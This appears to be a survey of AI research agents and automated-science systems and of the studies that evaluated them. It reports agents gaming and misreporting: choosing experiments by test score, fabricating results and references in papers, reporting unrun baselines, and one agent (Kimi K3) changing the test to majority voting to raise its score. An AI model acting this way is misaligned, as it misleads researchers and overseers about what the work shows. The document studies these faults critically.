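A more basic problem is that TASTE's answer key consists of opinions about studies nobody has run. Reviewers in the Si study also judged untested ideas, and the experiments overturned many of their judgments. A model could therefore disagree with the safety researchers and be right. TASTE can still test whether a model could stand in for a colleague's feedback, which is how Baig and colleagues hope to use such models. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, where experimental results determined the right answer, Claude Opus 5.5 chose its next experiment better than the best human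 attempts did. Having results to learn from is a plausible reason for the contrast, but the two tests also cover different fields and tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

### Choosing datasets, scores and results

The choices a system makes when testing an idea can make the result look better than it is. Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 for four such faults: picking easy datasets, letting test data leak into training, reporting only a flattering measure, and choosing which experiment to report based on its test score.

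The researchers invented a task so that no model could reproduce an answer from its training data. A program receives a row of coloured shapes and has to accept or reject it according to a hidden rule. For example, if the rule requires exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place, a row with a red triangle, blue square, green triangle, red triangle and yellow circle would pass. The same row with a blue triangle in fourth place would fail. Because the researchers wrote the rules and generated the rows, they could set the difficulty and knew every correct answer.

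**Datasets.** Each system had to choose four of 20 datasets. The datasets had meaningless names, but each was listed with the best previous score on it, and easier datasets had higher scores. The AI Scientist-v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the researchers hid the scores. In 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty. Both systems chose before running any experiments, so neither could have picked datasets because its own method had done well on them.

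**Leaked test data.** The researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the test labels. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs after replacing the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself. The resulting papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. Seven of its 20 runs ended within four points of 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so it often had no good result to exaggerate.

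**Measures of success.** The systems could report two scores, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. If a program gets a row with four kinds of shape right and a row with one kind wrong, its ordinary accuracy is 50% but its shape-weighted accuracy is 4/5, or 80%. The researchers added errors that lowered one score more than the other, then checked whether the systems hid the lower score, and found no sign that they did. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape score in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, even when it was the lower one. The AI Scientist-v2 used some other measure instead of either score in 16 of 40 runs.

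The most serious fault was in how the systems chose which experiment to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments from the systems' own projects and ranked them by performance. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A selection step that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

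| Experiment selected | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the scores were reversed, The AI Scientist-v2 picked the worst experiment about half the time. Agent Laboratory was less affected and still preferred the best one. Real test and validation scores usually agree, so the systems would rarely make such a bad choice in normal use. But when a system chooses by test score, no untouched data remains for checking how much of that score is luck.

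This fault should be fairly easy to fix, because the test scores were included in the experiment output that the selection step read. Withholding the test labels until the end, as Meta's AIRA2 does, would remove the problem. The experiments covered only two systems, with models from 2025, and other systems may have different faults.

### Finding the faults afterwards

The success rates for using a language model to find faults, 51% from the paper alone and 74% with logs and code as well, come from the same experiments. For each type of fault, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The systems had never leaked test data into training, so the researchers put that fault into the code by hand and edited the logs to match. They also inserted cases of misused measures. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

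Logs and code helped the model most in detecting leaked test data, raising its accuracy from 46% to 80%. With the paper alone, the model caught only 32% of the cases in which a system had chosen a result by its test score. A paper that omits the discarded experiments gives readers no sign of this selection.

Even with everything available, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects and caught 78% of the faulty ones. If one paper in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the model's warnings about it would be correct. A conference could use such a tool to decide which papers to inspect, but not to reject them. The model was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is small and now old, and a current model would probably do better.

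### How agents treat evidence

Luo and colleagues looked at decisions that affect a reported score. Ríos-García and colleagues examined the steps between a question and a conclusion by running agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. In some domains, such as simulating molecules, the agent mainly had to carry out a known procedure correctly. In others, it had to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metals dissolved in a liquid or work out a hidden electrical circuit from measurements.

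The researchers labelled the steps in a sample of the runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and recorded which steps depended on which. In the metals task, an agent might add chloride, see a white solid form and suspect silver. Lead and mercury can also produce a white solid, so a careful chemist would add ammonia, which dissolves the silver compound. An agent that reported silver from the white solid alone would have left its hypothesis untested.

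| What happened at some point in the run | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without designing a test | 53% |
| It revised a belief because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| It brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

In 71% of the runs, the agent never updated a belief. The pattern was similar whatever the task required, although an expert would work differently when following a procedure than when investigating an unknown sample.

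The 68% is the share of runs in which an agent ignored at least one result, not the share of results ignored. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks that mostly involved following a procedure, where an unused result may do little harm, and it was 60% in tasks that depended on hypotheses. There is also no obvious target for the 26%, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. The researchers compared the agents with an ideal of scientific reasoning, not with working scientists, who also neglect results and cling to hypotheses.

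Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, also did the labelling. In 25 runs that the researchers checked, its labels agreed with a person's 96% of the time, slightly more often than two people agreed with each other. The other two models were GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B. Stronger models have since replaced all three, but the habit may have lasted, since Claude Opus 5.5 often kept its old answer in the altered-data test even when the data contradicted it.

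### Model or scaffold

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds cannot repair this reasoning and that developers will have to train models differently. Part of their case is a statistical analysis of what predicts success. They first gave each model separate questions on the knowledge and the reasoning that each domain requires. They then estimated the model's ability with a standard formula from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer is

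1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. If a is 1 and its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%.

The second step was to predict whether an agent would complete a task from these abilities, the domain, the scaffold and other factors. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation the analysis could explain, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The paper's abstract attributes the 41.4% to the base model as a whole, but the figure refers to the reasoning ability estimated from those questions.

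The small figure for scaffolds depends on which two scaffolds the researchers compared. Both ran the model in a simple loop and differed mainly in whether the model wrote its tool calls as ordinary text or in a fixed format, while the three models differed widely in ability. The scaffold's share would probably have been larger if the comparison had included a tree search like AIDE's, given the tenfold gap between scaffolds on MLE-bench.

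A second experiment supports their conclusion better. The researchers started agents partway through a task by giving them the opening steps of an earlier successful run. In procedural domains such as predicting a material's properties, one or two steps were enough to improve results. In planning chemical syntheses, identifying molecules and identifying metals, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. They were also unreliable at identifying molecules and metals, where the chance of succeeding every time fell below 5% after four to six attempts.

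### Making agents record their hypotheses

Other researchers have tried to change the reasoning through the scaffold. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) describes a system that requires an agent to record every hypothesis with a probability that it is true. The agent can change this probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It can declare a hypothesis supported once the probability reaches 0.8 and refuted once it falls to 0.2. One hypothesis started at 0.35 and was refuted at 0.16. If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it has to shelve it and give a reason. Nothing in the record can be deleted, so a person can follow each hypothesis from start to finish.

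The system was tested with GPT-5.5 on questions about crystals. The agent had to determine which structure a particular computer model predicts for each compound in a family, and explain the pattern. An ordinary planning agent with the same model and computing tools spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the register, the agent updated its beliefs after receiving evidence 78% of the time.

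Some of this difference arises because only one agent had a tool for recording beliefs. The planning agent may have revised its beliefs without recording them. The comparison also used just three runs of each agent and did not establish which one reached better explanations. Some evidence suggests that the recorded beliefs responded to results. On one question, the agent with the tool gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, lowered it to 0.14 after testing, proposed a refined version at 0.58 and rejected that too. But it never overturned a hypothesis it had initially rated above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that either the agent gave high ratings only when it was right, or it did not test the hypotheses it rated highly hard enough.

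*Stateful Discovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) compared systems by the quality of their conclusions. Its agent receives a dataset without a question and must find something worth claiming. For each pattern, the agent records a main hypothesis, rival explanations and checks for errors in the data, and it keeps a claim provisional while the evidence is weak. In one study of reading speed and accuracy among people with dyslexia, it found a significant effect that did not hold up reliably when it resampled the data, so it reported the claim cautiously. On 31 of 40 datasets, a judge preferred its claims to those of the closest competing system.

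All the systems in that comparison used the same base model, so the result suggests that a scaffold can improve how agents handle evidence. However, the judge was another language model, and it scored how well the claims matched the analysis, not whether they were true.

### Checking the result instead

Another reply is that the reasoning doesn't matter if someone can check the result. A proof that passes Lean's checks is correct however it was found. Anthropic makes a similar argument for its automated alignment researchers, which it considers comparatively safe because their fixes are tested on a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. Ríos-García and colleagues answer that a correct result from careless reasoning gives no assurance that the system will solve the next problem correctly.

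The more of a claim a check covers, the more it can replace good reasoning. A proof checker covers the whole theorem. A scientific explanation usually extends to conditions nobody has tried, while a benchmark covers only the cases it includes.

*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) shows what can go wrong in the last case. Eulig asked coding agents whether the arrival times of light at a detector buried in ice could distinguish electrons from muons, their heavier relatives. The agents could run a physics simulation and choose what to measure. In seven of 28 attempts, including four of 20 with Claude Opus 4.6, an agent reported a measurement that worked on the data it presented but defended it with physics that was wrong or went beyond what it had tested.

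Three agents made the same mistake. They measured the share of light that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event's own duration. In one agent's data, this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons at a distance of 10 metres. The agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial flash. Electrons produce much more light, so an occasional late arrival stretches the event and pushes most of the light into its first quarter. When Eulig used a fixed window of one billionth of a second on the same data, the share was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, which means the muons had the sharper flash. At 25 metres, the agents' measurement no longer separated the particles.

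The agents did use evidence in some cases. Eulig gave five of them a partly false hint, and all five rejected the false part after looking at the data. But one then defended its choice of measurement with three claims that its own tables contradicted.

Two checks together caught all seven cases. The first repeated the measurement under different conditions, such as a greater distance. This check requires only the agent's claim and exposes explanations that overgeneralize. The second recomputed the result with a measurement known to be right, which nobody has in open discovery.

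## Research by general coding agents (2026)

Eulig tested general coding agents, products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that programmers use to read files, write code and run commands. These agents have no built-in research procedure, unlike The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, which led a language model through fixed steps from an idea or literature search to a finished paper. In 2026, researchers found that a coding agent with brief instructions could do much of the same work.

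In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe making this change. They had built several generations of research tools in which a person directed the work and checked each result. They replaced these tools with off-the-shelf coding agents, giving them a short statement of scope, a folder of papers and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. The agents produced results within a day, and within weeks they had written notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science. The researchers concluded that their tools had mostly hindered the work. However, most of the new work came from newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so it is hard to tell how much dropping the tools helped.

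Developers still build specialised pipelines. *EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Huawei that stores failed ideas and successful coding methods for use in later projects. A conference track for AI scientists accepted all six of the pipeline's papers.

### autoresearch and FARS

Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, shows how little software a research loop needs. It has three main files. A person writes the instructions in one, another contains fixed code for preparing data and measuring results, and the agent edits the third, which trains a small language model for five minutes at a time. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on, and lower is better. *Part III*, an online account of automated discovery, reports that autoresearch ran 700 experiments in two days and cut the time needed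 to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by 11%. The task is predefined because a person set the goal and the score.

FARS, from the company Analemma, is a specialised pipeline built to write papers in bulk. Separate agents handle ideas, planning, experiments and writing in a shared workspace. Zhang and colleagues cite a reported cost of $104,000 for just over 100 papers, or about $1,040 each. The run continued, and *From FARS to Vibe Research*, by Ghebremeskel, Goredema and colleagues, gives final totals of $186,000 and 166 papers in 417 hours, or about one paper every two and a half hours.

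### ResearchArena: 117 papers at $9 each

Zhang and colleagues tested whether coding agents could match a pipeline like FARS. Their set-up, ResearchArena, gives an agent a topic and short guidelines for each stage of research. The guidelines specify what to deliver, such as a testable hypothesis or an experimental plan, but leave the research to the agent. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117 papers.

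Claude Code was the agent whose papers had scored level with human submissions on the manuscript alone. Its average was also above FARS's 5.06, and each paper cost about a hundredth as much. These scores came from an automated reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. The table shows them alongside the scores that the agents gave after seeing the artefacts, and what the researchers found when they inspected each paper.

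| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with artefacts | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper does not match artefacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Plan not carried out | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Experiments planned | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |

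The most serious failure was fabrication, in which a paper reported numbers that differed from the output files or described components missing from the code. Kimi Code sometimes reported baselines it had never run. Claude Code occasionally invented results when an experiment failed.

Many papers also had experiments that were too small to support a conclusion. An agent might test one model on one small dataset, or run a method only once even though its results vary by chance. Codex often acknowledged this by calling its papers pilot studies, but they still had little evidence.

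In the remaining failure, which the researchers call plan/execution mismatch, an agent left out a baseline or ablation that it had planned. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but spent the least time on its projects, about four hours compared with 13 for Claude Code. When Codex repeated the eight topics that needed graphics processors, this time using more powerful ones, its average score fell slightly.

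The average manuscript scores were also misleading. The automated reviewer gives no verdict, so the researchers judged from its comments whether each review amounted to an acceptance. By this measure, it accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those that ICLR had rejected, but only 41% of Claude Code's, even though Claude Code's papers had the same average score as human submissions. All three base models now have stronger successors, so the rates in the table may be out of date.

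### The Agentic Scientist: a contract before each experiment

Sakana AI's successor to The AI Scientist-v2 uses coding agents for every step but adds checks on their work. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, which starts with a research goal, a simple working program and a scorer. A person can write these or have an agent draft them. Several workers then investigate ideas in parallel and share their conclusions after each round.

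In each round, an ideation agent reads the earlier results but can't run experiments. It writes a contract with a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a list of conditions the work must meet. An execution agent then writes the program and tests it. The system records the contract as complete if the work meets every condition, even if the score doesn't improve. Separately, a program that runs correctly and scores higher becomes the worker's new best.

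After the search, other agents run ablations and baselines on the best program, changing one thing at a time. A writing agent drafts the paper along with a map linking each claim to its source, and an audit agent compares the claims with the data. If a number or conclusion overstates the results, the writing agent has to revise it.

| Part of the system | Earlier fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| Contract written before the experiment | Agents often stated hypotheses without designing a test |
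| Conditions the program must meet | The AI Scientist planned to compare several settings but ran only one |
| Final evaluation on separate data | The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory could choose results by their test scores |
| Ablations with one change each | DualScale's gain could have come from a larger network |
| Audit of claims against data | The AI Scientist called a worse result an "improvement" |

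The system does not address every earlier fault. It searches the literature systematically only when it writes the paper, so it could still pursue an idea that somebody has already published.

### What The Agentic Scientist found

The goal of one project was a better evolution strategy, a method that tries many random solutions and moves towards the ones that score best. The baseline was CMA-ES, a widely used strategy designed by people. The system added three tiny neural networks, with 364 parameters in total, to a version of CMA-ES. These networks can halve or double the size of CMA-ES's adjustments.

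During the search, the system tested its ideas on controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers later tried the finished method on seven other control tasks, with 16 runs of each. It matched or beat CMA-ES's average on five and did worse on two. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the method is better in general, because if the two methods were equally good and never tied, the new one would still win at least five of seven tasks about 23% of the time.

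Another project concerned a network that turns a document into small changes to a language model's weights, so that the model can answer questions about the document without rereading it. When a long document contained several facts, the model confused them. The system proposed using the question to choose which weight changes to apply, and accuracy on an artificial test rose from at most 52% to 91%. Two smaller adjustments to the method raised it to 98%. Lange and colleagues caution that nobody has tested the method beyond this task.

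The researchers ran ablations of the system on a different task, improving a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. The best result raised accuracy on unseen problems from 47.8% to 68.0%, mainly by combining published techniques. Two workers reached a single worker's best score in less than half the time, but four brought no further gain. Shared memory also sped up the search but did not significantly improve the final result. The choice of model also mattered. Kimi K3 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 for a quarter of the cost. GPT-5.6-Sol followed the instructions so literally that it never adjusted the training settings after changing the method.

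In two of Kimi K3's three runs, the agent also changed how the program was tested. It graded the majority vote over several answers instead of a single answer, which raised the score without improving the training. The instructions were to improve the training, but neither they nor the system's conditions required the test to stay the same. The researchers discovered the change only by inspecting the runs by hand.

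### A paper written with people

Researchers also used a development version of the system to produce a paper for ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. The paper was about error diffusion, a way of training neural networks without the usual step of passing detailed corrections backwards through the network. The researchers chose the topic, the benchmarks and the first conditions. The system extended the method from two classes to many and found a way to keep training stable. The extended method reached 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits and 61.7% on small photographs. The researchers then applied it to control tasks.

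Before submission, the researchers inserted text equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7%. They changed a claim that the method "significantly exceeds" the usual one to a claim that the two perform on par, removed citations that did not support the text, and cited the original work on error diffusion, which the draft had left out. The three reviewers recommended a strong acceptance, a weak acceptance and a weak rejection, and the conference accepted the paper as a talk. The researchers made larger changes afterwards, inserting another 32.8%. The acceptance is good evidence that the system can help researchers produce a publishable study, but it doesn't show what the system could publish alone.

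### Station: rediscovering withheld findings

The Agentic Scientist needs a score to guide its search, and many scientific questions have none. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested agents on such questions in an environment called Station. Six agents, based on models from three companies, chose their own research directions, ran experiments, wrote to one another and published papers that the others could read.

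Du and Chung worried about the streetlight effect, the tendency to study what is easy to measure instead of what matters. They added a supervisor agent to hold each agent to its chosen direction for a set period. They also made the agents stop every 50 rounds to consider whether a human researcher would find their work important.

Three of the five tasks came from recent ICLR papers. The agents received each paper's main question and experimental materials, but not its findings, and had no internet access. Du and Chung divided each paper's results into 10 to 12 findings and had a language model count how many appeared in the agents' reports with supporting evidence.

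| Question | Station | Codex with several agents | The AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing network form plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs follow a simple structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do networks represent the passage of time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

These papers may have been in some of the models' training data, but The AI Scientist-v2 used the same base models and recovered far less, so memory alone can't explain Station's lead. Without the supervisor and the pauses for reflection, Station's result on the first question fell to 57.9%, still far above the other systems. Chung is also a co-author of the paper that question is based on, so an independent replication would be useful.

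Station's agents were weaker when one finding had to build on another. They found signs of planning inside the game-playing network but did not discover that it plans forwards from its current position and backwards from its goal. On the question about time, they often tried to improve the networks' memory, which had a clear score, instead of explaining how it worked. An author of the planning paper rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with its findings and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, complaining that they dwelt on minor details.

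The other two tasks had no source paper. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a language model passes on a trait, such as a preference for cats, to a second model through training data that consist only of numbers. The agents found that the trait transferred best when the second model's training could change its weights in a moderate number of independent ways. Another team published the same result after the cutoff of the agents' training data. The agents also found that training only the early layers could restore a transfer that had failed, which Du and Chung believe is new.

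On the final task, the agents halved part of the output of the last two layers in a model that describes images, which raised its correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. Du and Chung ran each of these tasks once and searched the output for promising findings, so the examples don't show how often the agents produce something useful.

### ScientistTwo and its reviewers

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google pipeline that uses Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, for coding. The pipeline starts from a published machine-learning paper and its code, lists the method's limitations and proposes ways to overcome them. It tests promising ideas on part of the benchmark before the full benchmark, then runs ablations and writes a paper. An automated reviewer, ScholarPeer, scores the draft. If the score is below 8 out of 10, agents run more experiments to address the criticisms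 and revise the paper.

The system improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems. The average gain was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains raised the average. In one highlighted case, the average forecasting error fell by about 2.5%, from 0.1940 to 0.1892. The system chooses its best idea by comparing results on the full benchmark, which favours ideas that scored well by chance.

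Nam and colleagues report that its papers scored higher than accepted human papers from ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. They scored the papers with ScholarPeer and with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had no part in the revisions. The last row of the table weights each conference by its number of human papers.

| Source of the problems | Human papers, ScholarPeer | ScientistTwo, ScholarPeer | Human papers, Stanford | ScientistTwo, Stanford |
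|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| ICML 2026 spotlights | 6.9 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| All | 6.6 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 5.7 |

ScientistTwo has a clear lead only when its papers are scored by ScholarPeer, the reviewer it had revised them to satisfy. On the ICML problems, two rounds of revision raised the ScholarPeer score from 5.2 to 7.6, but the Stanford score only rose from 5.6 to 5.7. The comparison also excludes the 21 problems on which ScientistTwo failed. Ding and colleagues warn that automated reviewers reward confident overclaiming, and *MLReplicate* (2026) found that human reviewers judged AI-generated papers much more harshly than an automated reviewer did.

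Nine human reviewers provided better evidence by comparing 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted human papers. They rated the two groups equal overall, preferring ScientistTwo's choice of baselines and benchmarks but slightly preferring the human papers' methods. The system's developers ran this comparison, and ScientistTwo's papers had the advantage of starting from a successful method with working code. Still, the result is much better than in ResearchArena, where no paper met the standard of a leading conference. ScientistTwo took two to three days per problem and cost about $3,800, roughly 400 times as much as a ResearchArena paper.

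Some of that money paid for integrity checks. The researchers used an audit from an earlier Google system, which Meng and Pfister (2026) introduced in *Science One Framework*. It reruns the code to confirm the scores and checks for broken rules, false references and differences between the paper and the code. In 50 papers written without the agents that correct such faults, 19 of 1,840 references were false and 11 papers described their method inaccurately. With those agents, the audit found no faults in 49 papers. The reference figure and ResearchArena's measure different things, so they are not directly comparable, although the former looks far better. The 19 false references could be spread across as many as 19 of the 50 papers.

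### Scoring discoveries without an expected answer

Station's main test gave an agent no credit for a sound finding that the original researchers had missed. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) instead scores how well an agent supports its own claims. Its 40 tasks come from published studies in ten scientific fields. The agent receives the data and a neutral goal, but not the study's conclusions or method, and has to decide what is worth claiming.

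A language model gives each claim full, half or no credit on each of 29 items, based on the analyses the agent ran and the files it produced. Proposing a test without running it usually earns no credit. A well-supported null result can score as highly as a positive one.

| What the judge looks for | Points | Share earned by four agents |
|---|---|---|
| A traceable path from the data to the claim | 45 | 78–81% |
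| A result that survives changes in data or method | 15 | 9–14% |
| Tests of rival explanations | 15 | 11–16% |
| Confirmation on independent data | 10 | Under 1% |
| Something new compared with earlier literature | 10 | 83–87% |
| A future test that could overturn the claim | 5 | 29–33% |

If the agent's best claim scores S₁ and its second-best scores S₂, the score for the task is

0.6 × S₁ + 0.2 × S₂ + bonuses − penalty

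The bonuses give up to 10 points for making several well-supported claims and up to 10 for matching two findings from the original study. The penalty takes off up to 10 points for claims that the agent's own results contradict. Suppose an agent makes four separate claims, each scoring at least 40, and the best two score 58 and 50. Those two contribute 34.8 and 10 points. The four claims earn the full 10-point bonus, and matching one of the original findings adds 5, for a total of 59.8. An agent could earn up to 90 without matching either finding.

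The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex and two open-source agents, all with the same base model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their average scores ranged from 58.4 to 60.3, and the differences were not reliable. These scores overstate how well the agents did, because a claim that is new and carefully documented can earn about 44 points with almost no testing, and the agents earned most of their points this way. They rarely ran a simple baseline, looked for another explanation or measured how uncertain a result was. Models in TasteVal also often failed to check whether an improvement was real.

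The test may understate what current agents can do, because the researchers used a fast base model with its reasoning turned off and ran each task only once. Some tasks also came with a single dataset, which left little opportunity to confirm a result independently. The judge is another language model, and the weights reflect the designers' views about what makes a discovery credible. Even so, the method can credit a finding that nobody expected, which an ordinary answer key can't do.

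### Who set the goal and who judged the result

| System or test | Who set the goal | Who or what judged the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| autoresearch | A person, including the score | The score |
| FARS | People set the field, the system chose the questions | Mainly an automated reviewer |
| ResearchArena | People named the topic, the agent chose the question | Automated reviewers, then the researchers |
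| The Agentic Scientist | People, usually including the score | The score and an automated reviewer; conference reviewers for the ALIFE paper |
| Station | People set the question, the agents chose directions | A comparison with withheld findings; the researchers on two tasks |
| ScientistTwo | People chose a published problem with its benchmarks | Benchmarks, automated reviewers and nine people |
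| TruthInsightBench | People supplied data and a neutral goal, the agent chose its claims | A language model with a checklist |

The agents did best when people had supplied a clear problem and a way to measure progress. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on open problems from the same starting points as two human teams. After six days it had done substantial engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers. ScientistTwo used the same model for its coding, and human reviewers rated its papers equal to accepted ones. But ScientistTwo had ready-made datasets and scores and a more elaborate scaffold, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the task and how much from the system.

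In their own runs, Gusev and Bernal Neira specified only a scope, sometimes an entire field. They had checked only part of the resulting work, and they estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a computer had verified some of the proofs.
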